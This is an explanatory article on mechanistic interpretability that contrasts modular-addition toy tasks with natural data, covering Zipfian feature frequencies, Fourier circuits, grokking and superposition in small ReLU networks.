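# What exhaustive arithmetic tasks leave out: uniform, dense inputs and the sparse, heavy-tailed features of natural data

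## How do the inputs of an exhaustive arithmetic task differ from natural data?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers analyze the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes an input). Large models are mostly hard to analyze this way, and the most exact results come from very small networks trained on very small problems. These problems are often exhaustive tasks, meaning that a researcher can list every possible input, such as every pair of numbers below some limit.

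Text, photographs and speech differ from the inputs of an exhaustive arithmetic task, which can all be listed and occur equally often. Nobody can list every sentence of English, and a few English words appear constantly while a huge number almost never appear. How far a finding from exhaustive tasks holds for networks trained on natural data depends on which differences between the two kinds of input affect that finding.

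### Modular addition

The standard exhaustive task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way with a modulus of 12, so nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call the task "the fruit fly of grokking". Grokking is a sharp rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data.

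The best-known version comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used a modulus of 113, so each input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 112, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network was a one-layer transformer (a small version of the design behind today's language models) with 128-dimensional activations and a layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so every training pair had equal weight in every update.

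The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the number's position and a 0 everywhere else. This encoding carries no information about size, so to the untrained network, 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3. Pearce and colleagues explain for their own model, which used a modulus of 67, that multiplying a one-hot vector by a weight matrix picks out one column of the matrix. Each number therefore has its own column of weights, and the network must learn from examples how the columns should relate to one another.

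Each number appears in 225 of the 12,769 pairs, or 1.8% (113 with it in first place and 113 with it in second, counting the pair with it in both places only once). A 30% training set contains about 67 of these pairs, and the chance that a random split leaves out any number altogether is negligible. The test pairs are therefore new combinations of numbers the network has seen in training. The test also covers every possible input left out of training, which a test on natural data never does.

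### Features, dense and sparse

Comparing this with natural data requires a unit smaller than the whole input. Interpretability researchers use the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They consider counting any function of the input as a feature, or only properties that humans can understand, but settle loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The mathematics depends more on how a network stores features than on the exact definition. In their account, each feature i has a direction W_i in activation space, and when several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + ….

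A feature's activation probability is the share of inputs on which its strength is not zero. The feature is dense if this probability is near 1 and sparse if it is near 0. The sum of the activation probabilities of all features is the average number of features active on an input.

The raw inputs of modular addition look sparse, but the trained network converts them into dense features. With a modulus of 113, "the first number is 57" is true of fewer than one pair in a hundred. The network turns each number into Fourier features, which are sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies over the input numbers. These are about as dense as features can be. With this modulus (an odd number), a cosine wave of this kind is never exactly zero at a whole number, and a sine wave is zero only at 0. Nanda and colleagues call their network "sparse" because it uses only a handful of the possible frequencies,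 but each of those is active on nearly every input.

### Four differences

Modular addition and natural data differ in at least four ways that are easy to run together:

1. Frequency. Inputs are equally common, or a few are very common and most are rare.
2. Density. Features are active on nearly every input, or on very few.
3. Crowding. The network needs fewer features than it has dimensions, or many more.
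4. Rule. One rule gives the answer for every input, or the task contains many unrelated facts that a network has to learn one at a time.

Modular addition is at the simple end of all four. Its inputs occur equally often, and its features are dense. Nanda and colleagues found that the network computes its answers from just 10 directions in the 512-dimensional space of its neuron activations. They describe the task as "solved with a single circuit" (a set of components that together carry out one computation) and contrast this with larger models, which use more circuits for much harder tasks.

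Natural text is near the other end, with some exceptions. The vocabulary alone gives a lower bound on crowding. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions, and more abstract concepts add to that number. Language has many rules, such as those for English plurals, but it also contains a great many facts that can't be derived from a rule. For example, knowing the capital of France doesn't help someone work out the capital of Peru.

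The four properties don't always occur together, and researchers have separated them in experiments. A vocabulary of 50,000 equally common words, for example, has no skew, yet each word is rare, at 0.002% of all draws. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with data of this type. In their synthetic inputs, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and in practice they gave all the features the same S. Raising S makes every feature sparser but keeps them all equally frequent. They did let features differ in importance, meaning how heavily the training objective penalizes an error on each one. Importance and frequency are separate settings, although in ordinary training a common feature contributes more to the total penalty because it appears more often.

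Liu and colleagues adapted that model so that frequencies could differ too. They gave the feature of rank i an activation probability proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α controls the skew, and at α = 0 all features are equally frequent. They could separately vary density (how many features are active at once) by setting the sum of the probabilities, and crowding by setting the number of dimensions available to hold the features.

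How often each input appears can also vary without changing the rule. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes networks that memorize made-up facts, each a triple linking an entity to something else by one of three relations. In one experiment the triples appear with very unequal probabilities, but the task is still to memorize a list of facts. One could likewise keep the rule of modular addition but make some pairs of numbers much more common than others.

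Only two of the four properties, the input frequencies and the rule, are facts about the data alone, and someone who knows the task can state them before training begins. Density and crowding describe features, and which features a network uses depends partly on the solution it finds. A network that stored the answers to modular addition as a lookup table would need thousands of features, each active on a single pair of inputs. Its features would be sparse and crowded, even though its inputs would still be equally frequent and governed by the same rule.

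*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) describes two other properties of natural data. It is bursty, meaning that a rare name that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon, and the meaning of its items changes with context. The paper also notes that equal frequencies are not unique to arithmetic tasks, since standard supervised training, in which a network learns to label examples, typically presents each class equally often.

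### What a heavy tail does to a sample

Here, a distribution is heavy-tailed when a few items are common and very many rare items together hold a substantial share of the probability. Word frequencies are the classic example. If the words in a large body of text are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of each is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second word is about half as common as the first, and the hundredth is about a hundredth as common. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it in the 1930s. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation to a 1916 publication by Estoup and reports that the law holds approximately in almost all languages. More generally, frequency may be proportional to 1/rank^α, where α is close to 1 for many natural languages.

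In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows Zipf's law exactly, with exponent 1, the word of rank r has probability 1/(11.4 × r). Dividing by 11.4, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose we draw 12,769 words from this vocabulary, one for each pair in the modular addition task.

The top word accounts for about 8.8% of the draws, or some 1,120 of them. A word of rank r has an expected count of 1,120/r, which falls to one at about rank 1,120. The remaining 48,880 or so words each have an expected count below one, but together they make up about a third of the draws, around 4,250. Those draws fall on roughly 3,800 different words, most of which appear exactly once.

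After 12,769 different pairs of numbers, a learner has seen every input in the arithmetic task. After 12,769 words in the Zipf sample, about nine-tenths of the vocabulary has not appeared, and the next word has about a 28% chance of being new. Each number in the arithmetic task appears in 1.8% of pairs, and only the four most common words in the Zipf sample appear more often than that.

More data helps, though slowly. With ten times as many draws, words down to a rank of about 11,200 have an expected count of at least one, and about 13% of draws are still of rarer words. Real collections of text are much larger, but they also contain far more names, facts and combinations of words than the 50,000 words in this vocabulary.

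The harm from the tail depends on both the skew and how much information each rare word adds to what the common words supply. If one rule covered all 50,000 words, a learner could pick it up from the common ones and apply it to the rest. Sums follow such a rule, but the meanings of words mostly have to be learned separately.

### Are features inside a model unequally frequent too?

A network might in principle turn skewed inputs, such as words, into features that are used about equally often. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check this against. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder instead, which rewrites the network's activations in terms of a few active items from a large learned dictionary, and then count how often each item is active.

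In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) made an early count of how often dictionary items activate in openly available autoencoders. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf curve (R² = 0.982, where 1 is a perfect fit), with an exponent of about 1 for activations the size of those in the small language model GPT-2. Ayonrinde then built a new autoencoder that gave each dictionary item a quota, the number of tokens in a batch on which it could be active. One version gave every item the same quota, and another set the quotas by a Zipf curve. The Zipf version did better by more than 10% on "loss recovered", which measures how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations. This is good evidence against equal frequencies but weaker evidence for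 Zipf's law in particular, since other skewed curves might also have beaten equal quotas.

Newer measurements all show the skew, but its exact shape varies. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of three sizes on Google's Gemma-2-2b. They found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 in the middle of the ranking, but the rarest items were rarer than the curve predicts. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, studied models that search text collections and found that the dictionary items had roughly Zipfian frequencies, with a group of extremely common items at the top and then a gentler slope than natural words have. Han, Park and Seo (2026), in *Visual Words Meet BM25*, found the pattern in images too, with fitted exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 on seven datasets. At most 1.83% of the items in use were active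 in more than half of the images.

All of these are counts of dictionary items, and how an autoencoder learns affects how often its items fire. Ayonrinde also found that the fit failed for the rarest items, and suspected that they had received too few training updates to become useful. So the skew looks secure across text, images and several kinds of model, but the measurements are least trustworthy in the tail, where natural data differs most from modular addition.

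*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives a sense of what specialists now regard as realistic. It has 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension, whereas the modular addition network reads its answers from 10 directions in a 512-dimensional space. Base activation probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and on average 34 features are active at once. These figures reflect design choices rather than measurements of natural data, and the chosen power-law exponent of 0.5 gives a much flatter distribution than the values near 1 that others have found for language models.

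Language models also have dense features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dictionary items active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were by-products of the sparse autoencoder. They removed the directions these items occupied from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense items. Removing an equally large set of ordinary items did not have that effect, so the density comes from the model's activations. Some of the dense items track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is useful at every token, much as the Fourier features are useful for every sum.

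## What do networks learn when every input counts equally?

Small networks trained on modular addition usually learn to represent numbers as angles. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding two of them means turning through one angle and then the other. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the final angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113.

### Adding numbers as angles

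Two values are enough to represent an angle: its cosine and its sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle. With a modulus of p, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is how many times the points wind around the circle as a runs through all its values. Writing w for 2πk/p, the computation that Nanda and colleagues recovered from their network's weights has four steps:

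1. Replace the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.
4. Add up the scores from the different frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

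The third step needs no further multiplication of inputs. The score equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store.

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, neighboring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and its sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. The seven possible answers then score as follows:

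| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but it leads the next-best answer by only 0.38. With two frequencies, the lead is 1.60. Adding frequency 3, the only other one available with this modulus, gives the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

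The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998. At frequency 14, the wrong answers 8 away from the right one score 0.998, but at frequency 35 they score −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. Answers 16 away still score well at both frequencies, and a third frequency lowers their combined score.

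### Inside the trained network

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of the 56 frequencies available with a modulus of 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of its 512 neurons (84.6%), waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

A weighted sum of the five waves also explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) fell by 70%. Deleting the ten directions that carry the waves in the neurons' activations instead raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the loss from rating all 113 answers as equally likely.

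The second step of the recipe multiplies waves together, but a network mostly adds. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that neurons can still do this step by constructing a full set of weights by hand. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the result. Squaring A + B gives A² + 2AB + B², and the product 2AB contains a wave in a + b, which the network needs. It also contains a wave in a − b, and the two squares contribute waves in 2a and 2b. Neurons of the same frequency have different phases, so their waves start at different points of the cycle. With the right phases, the useful waves line up at the output and the others mostly cancel. Extra neurons repeat the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation but adds no new features.

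Most networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 23. When they replaced the ReLU with squaring, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100%. They also proved that the outputs of a large, well-balanced group of squaring neurons add up to a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, where a and b are the numbers being added. The false peaks never fully disappear, but the network still answers correctly because the true peak is higher.

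### Dense features with room to spare

For any prime modulus p above 2, the cosine waves cos(2πka/p) are never exactly zero, even though most entries of the one-hot inputs are zero. A cosine of zero would require 4ka to be an odd multiple of p, which is impossible because 4ka is even and an odd multiple of an odd number is odd.

With a modulus of 113, the cosine is never exactly zero, and it is smaller than 0.1 in size for only 8 of the 113 numbers. The waves in a + b are near zero equally rarely, because every remainder comes from exactly 113 pairs. Individual ReLU neurons can output zero on many pairs, but the waves that the output weights form from the whole group of neurons are active on nearly all pairs.

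These features also take up little space. Each frequency needs two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies need 10 of the 128 dimensions in which the network represents a number. All 56 would need 112, which would still fit. A single number with 113 possible values never needs more than 113 dimensions, whatever features the network learns. The network that He and colleagues trained used all 11 frequencies available to it, which took up 22 dimensions among 512 neurons.

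This count assumes that the neurons of one frequency share two dimensions, which Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. Zhong and colleagues had earlier reported that networks learn modular addition in two ways. A "clock" network adds the angles of two points on a circle, which gives another point on the circle, while a "pizza" network adds their coordinates, which can give a point anywhere in a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two designs supposed to produce these versions learned nearly the same thing. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency. Later layers turned the disc into something close to a circle. A third design, which received the two numbers through separate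 weights, needed four dimensions per frequency. Even with four, all 56 frequencies would fit easily among 512 neurons.

In a disc network, the strength of each frequency's signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are on that frequency's circle, and the signal is very weak when they are almost opposite. For an odd modulus they are never exactly opposite, so the feature stays dense. A pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another.

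With so much room, the network has little reason to give two waves overlapping directions. Overlap would also be costly, because waves that are active on nearly every pair would disturb each other on nearly every pair. (The toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues works out when overlap is worth its cost.)

### How each neuron ends up with one frequency

Before training, a neuron's weights are random, so they contain some of every frequency. He and colleagues tracked how this mixture changes during training when the initial weights are small. Each frequency in a neuron starts with some strength and some misalignment between the phases of the neuron's input and output weights. In the trained network, the output phase is twice the input phase. A frequency grows faster the closer it is to that relation and the stronger it already is. A small initial advantage therefore increases until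 one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random initial weights determine each frequency's ticket.

Chance decides the outcome because the inputs favor no frequency over any other. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, showed this by changing how the numbers are encoded. For a modulus of 20, they replaced the one-hot vector, which contains all frequencies in equal strength, with a pattern made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies in order of strength, starting with the strongest. In their theory, which assumes small initial weights, the minimum wait for a frequency scales with the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long.

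Every pair of numbers was still equally common in that experiment, so treating inputs equally doesn't by itself make the features interchangeable. The one-hot encoding also contributes. The random choice of frequencies also fits the results of Nanda and colleagues, who repeated their training from four other random starts. All four networks used waves, but each had three or four key frequencies, and these differed from run to run.

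### From memorized answers to a rule

These networks can fit their training data by memorizing the answers instead of learning the rule, and in the grokking experiments they memorize first. In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, the network fit its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them but still failed on the test pairs. The test loss fell sharply only after about 9,400 passes.

They knew which five frequencies the finished network would use, so they deleted those frequencies from the scores at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. At first this loss fell, so the network was fitting those pairs without the waves. From about pass 1,400 it rose steadily, so the network was relying more and more on the waves for answers it already had right. The rule developed over some 8,000 passes while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Keeping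 only the key frequencies improved accuracy during this period, which suggests that leftovers from memorization were masking a rule that already worked. The sudden improvement came when those leftovers disappeared.

The main cause in this network is weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each training step. A weight stays away from zero only if it reduces the loss enough to offset the pull. Memorizing requires more weight for each additional pair, while the Fourier solution needs the same amount however many pairs it covers. Because modular addition has no exceptions to memorize, the network can drop everything else once it has learned the rule.

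The leftovers are easy to see in a simpler example from Pearce and colleagues. They trained a network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 0s and 1s to say whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. While it was memorizing, the network had large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumped as the last of these weights faded. The training loss rose slightly just before the jump, as weight decay made the weights smaller but the network a little less accurate on its training data.

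The number of training pairs affects grokking, as we would expect if grokking depends on the relative penalties for memorizing the pairs and learning the rule. With a modulus of 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 passes when they trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. At 30% to 50%, the network learned the rule late, and at 60% or more it learned the rule without delay. With a modulus of 53, there are only 2,809 pairs, so memorizing them incurs little penalty, and the network learned the rule only after they raised the weight decay fivefold. Grokking also disappeared when they trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, since memorizing pairs that would almost never recur had no benefit.

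*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, credits Varma and colleagues with explaining grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a more confident answer for a given amount of weight. They also predicted from this that a network that has learned the rule would go back to memorizing if training continued on too few examples, which is called "ungrokking", and experiments confirmed the prediction.

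Weight decay isn't the only possible cause, though. Gromov got grokking using plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss and no weight decay or similar penalty. Adding such penalties helped the networks learn the rule sooner and from less data. Nanda and colleagues used a different loss, and their networks did need some kind of regularization. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never worked.

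The training pairs also don't always count equally. He et al. studied grokking in a network that adds the vectors for its two numbers, so it can't tell 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. A sum that appears in the training set in both orders therefore has twice the weight of one that appears in only one order. Early in training, the network memorized the sums that appeared in both orders, and its accuracy on the others dropped to zero. It learned those only afterwards. A twofold difference in frequency was enough to determine the order of memorization, even in a task that people use as an example of uniform data.

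### The same waves in few neurons or in nearly all

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested part of the idea that the tidy structure of these networks comes from the tidy task. They kept the data, the network and its initial weights the same and changed only the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. They used a modulus of 31 and a network with 256 neurons in its first hidden layer.

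They measured how widely the computation was spread by taking the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights and dividing (sum of a)² by the sum of a². This effective count is 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if only one neuron has any. Standard training with Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, gave about 154 and left about 84 neurons almost unused. When the researchers rescaled each neuron's learning signal to the same size without changing its direction, the count rose to about 254. In a network with 2,048 neurons, the count was 332 with standard training and 2,046 with rescaling.

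Their explanation again involves weight decay. Each update to a neuron combines a learning signal with weight decay's pull toward zero, and the neuron fades when the signal is small compared with the pull. Two further tests support this: adjusting only the pull, neuron by neuron, spread the computation just as widely, while equalizing the signals but keeping each neuron's ratio of signal to pull fixed left the computation concentrated. How widely the computation spreads therefore depends a good deal on the details of the training method. In a transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the learning signal, the computation was already widely spread when weight decay was not applied to the network's normalization settings.

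Both kinds of network rely on the same Fourier computation, with some differences. A formula made only of waves, fitted to either network's scores on the training pairs, gives the right answer for every test pair. But waves of the expected form explain 57% of the variance in the standard network's scores and 42% in the equalized network's, far less than the 95% Nanda and colleagues found in their network. The equalized network also depends on more frequencies. When Sager and colleagues kept only the six strongest frequencies in each network's input weights, accuracy fell to 69% in the equalized network and 86% in the standard one. With all frequencies in place, the equalized network's test accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the standard network's.

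The choice affects how many neurons a network can lose and how quickly it learns a new task. The standard network kept more than 90% accuracy after losing the least important 62% of its neurons, while the spread-out one could lose only 20%. Random deletions did more damage to the standard network. The standard network also learned subtraction faster afterwards, in 640 passes rather than 1,540, largely because it could use its idle neurons. So the number of neurons in a circuit depends partly on how the network was trained. Sager and colleagues found the same effect in a language model with 30 million parameters, where balancing the weight decay cut the share of nearly unused neurons from 24% to 1.3%.

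However, spreading a computation over more neurons doesn't make its features more crowded. A modulus of 31 gives only 15 frequencies, and a cosine and a sine of each for both input numbers make 60 dimensions. This limit comes from the task, so it is well below 256 whichever learning rule produces the network.

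## Why does superposition need sparse features?

The modular addition network has more dimensions than it needs, so each feature can have its own direction. Large networks have far more features than dimensions, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network with more than m features can either leave some out or use superposition, which gives features overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings of other features change too.

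Whether superposition is worth the interference it causes depends mainly on how often the features are active. The standard demonstration is Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which is small enough to analyze almost completely.

### A network with too few dimensions

The network receives a list x of n feature values and has to reproduce it after squeezing it through m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. It first computes h = Wx, which adds up the feature directions W_i, each multiplied by the value of its feature. It then reads the values back using the same directions:

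x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i · W_j, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles. On the diagonal it is the squared length of W_i, roughly 1 for a feature the network represents and 0 for one it ignores. The bias b adds a fixed number to each output, and the ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature i weighted by its importance I_i:

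L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks, which gives a loss proportional to

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The two sums are the feature benefit and interference terms. The feature benefit term shrinks as more features get directions of length 1, and the interference term grows as directions overlap. In a linear network, representing more than m features always adds more interference than benefit, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

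The ReLU changes the interference term. On an input where only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of that feature is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

If W_i · W_j is negative and the bias is zero, the reading for the inactive feature j falls below zero. The ReLU then correctly sets it to zero, so negative overlap causes no error on this input. A negative bias can remove small positive overlaps; a bias of −0.1, for example, cancels an overlap of 0.1. The bias also lowers the output for active features, but the network can compensate with slightly longer directions.

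*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no method of reading the network's state could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

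### Why rare activity makes overlap cheap

The loss over all inputs is an average over cases with different numbers of active features. Elhage and colleagues write it as

L = (1−S)ⁿL_n + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹L_1 + SⁿL_0

where S is the probability that a feature is zero and L_k covers the inputs with exactly k active features. L_0 only penalizes positive biases. As S approaches 1, L_0 and L_1 dominate, and L_1 is where the ReLU can filter out interference.

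With 20 independent features, each active with probability q = 1 − S, inputs divide up as follows:

| q | None active | One active | Two active | Three or more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 0.01, inputs with one active feature outnumber those with several by almost ten to one. At q = 0.5, only about one input in 50,000 has a single active feature, so an arrangement that works only on such inputs is nearly useless.

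The number of features matters as well as q. With 10,000 features and q = 0.01, about 100 are active at once, and inputs with a single active feature almost never occur. Elhage and colleagues point out that trained toy networks often arrange features in small groups that interfere only within the group. Interference then depends on how often two features in the same group are active together, which can be rare even when many features are active overall.

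### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, and simple algebra can compare the options. Each feature is independently active with probability q, and its value when active is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

The network can share the dimension by giving the features opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with zero bias. The stored number is then x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active and the smaller value is t, the larger feature's output is too low by t, and the smaller feature's output is zero, which is also too low by t. The squared errors add up to 2t². The average of t² for two such values is 1/6, so the summed squared error averages 1/3 when both features are active. This happens with probability q², so the expected error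 over all inputs is q²/3.

Alternatively, the network can store the first feature exactly and always output the mean, q/2, for the second. The expected squared error is the variance of the second feature, q/3 − q²/4.

| q | Sharing the dimension | Dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

If two features each appear independently with probability q, letting them share a dimension produces less expected error than dropping one of them when q is below 4/7. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears, so the expected error is roughly proportional to q. Sharing causes an error only when both features appear together, so the expected error is proportional to q². For small q, dropping a feature produces about 1/q times as much expected error as sharing.

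The exact threshold depends on the setup, including what the network outputs for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues consider features that are either on, with probability q, or off. Sharing gives a loss of 2q², while dropping a feature and outputting zero for it gives a loss of q, so sharing has the lower loss when q is below 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead of zero, the loss from dropping it is q − q² and the threshold falls to 1/3.

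Training can also adjust the weights and the bias. Suppose the network keeps opposite directions but uses W = (1/√2, −1/√2) and a bias of q/2, so that the first output becomes ReLU((x_1 − x_2 + q)/2). Without the ReLU, the loss would be exactly the same as from dropping a feature. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which makes the loss slightly lower at any q below 1 for the uniform values used here. But the loss is only about 1% lower at q = 0.7, so sharing makes a large difference only when the features are sparse.

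At q = 1, the adjusted version has a loss of 1/12, the same as dropping a feature or storing the average of the two. One dimension can hold one number about the pair, and when both features are always active, the loss is the same whether that number is the first feature, the difference or the average. Elhage and colleagues observe more generally that fully dense data don't favor directions that line up with individual features. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Tom McGrath, who calculated the exact loss for a two-feature network without biases. When the features are dense and both are important, the weights can settle near (1/√2, 1/√2), which is the averaging solution. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

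Superposition needs the ReLU as well as sparsity. In the on-or-off version, the best linear reading of the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share explained approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

### From dense to sparse in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions at several levels of sparsity. Each feature was 30% less important than the one before it (I_i = 0.7^i). A linear network represented the five most important features at every level of sparsity. A ReLU network did the same when the features were fully dense, and ignored the other fifteen.

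As the features became sparser, the ReLU network represented more of them. The less important features overlapped first, forming pairs with opposite directions, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature shared its direction with others, and the network used negative biases to suppress small positive overlaps. A larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

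A network that has two dimensions for five features represents more of them as they become sparser. When the features are dense, it represents two, at right angles. When each feature is zero on 80% of inputs, it represents four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

To see how sharp these changes are, they went back to two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions, where the network either ignores the second feature, shares the dimension between the two, or gives the whole dimension to the second.

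The calculation above explains the shape of the map. If the second feature has importance I ≤ 1, sharing with weights of 1 and −1 gives a loss of (1 + I)q²/6, while dropping the second feature gives a loss of I(q/3 − q²/4). Sharing gives the lower loss when q is below 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 4/7 when the features are equally important but only 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important. A minor feature therefore has to be much sparser before representing it is worth the interference with a major one. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the boundary because the losses of the two arrangements cross there.

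Later work supports the main pattern. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found the same abrupt changes in ordinary toy networks, and a network with one dimension for two features did not represent the second when the features were dense. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that when networks had as many dimensions as features, no features overlapped at any of seven sparsity levels. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features overlapped others when each was zero on only 30% of inputs. So features don't have to be very sparse to start sharing dimensions, but there do have to be more features than dimensions.

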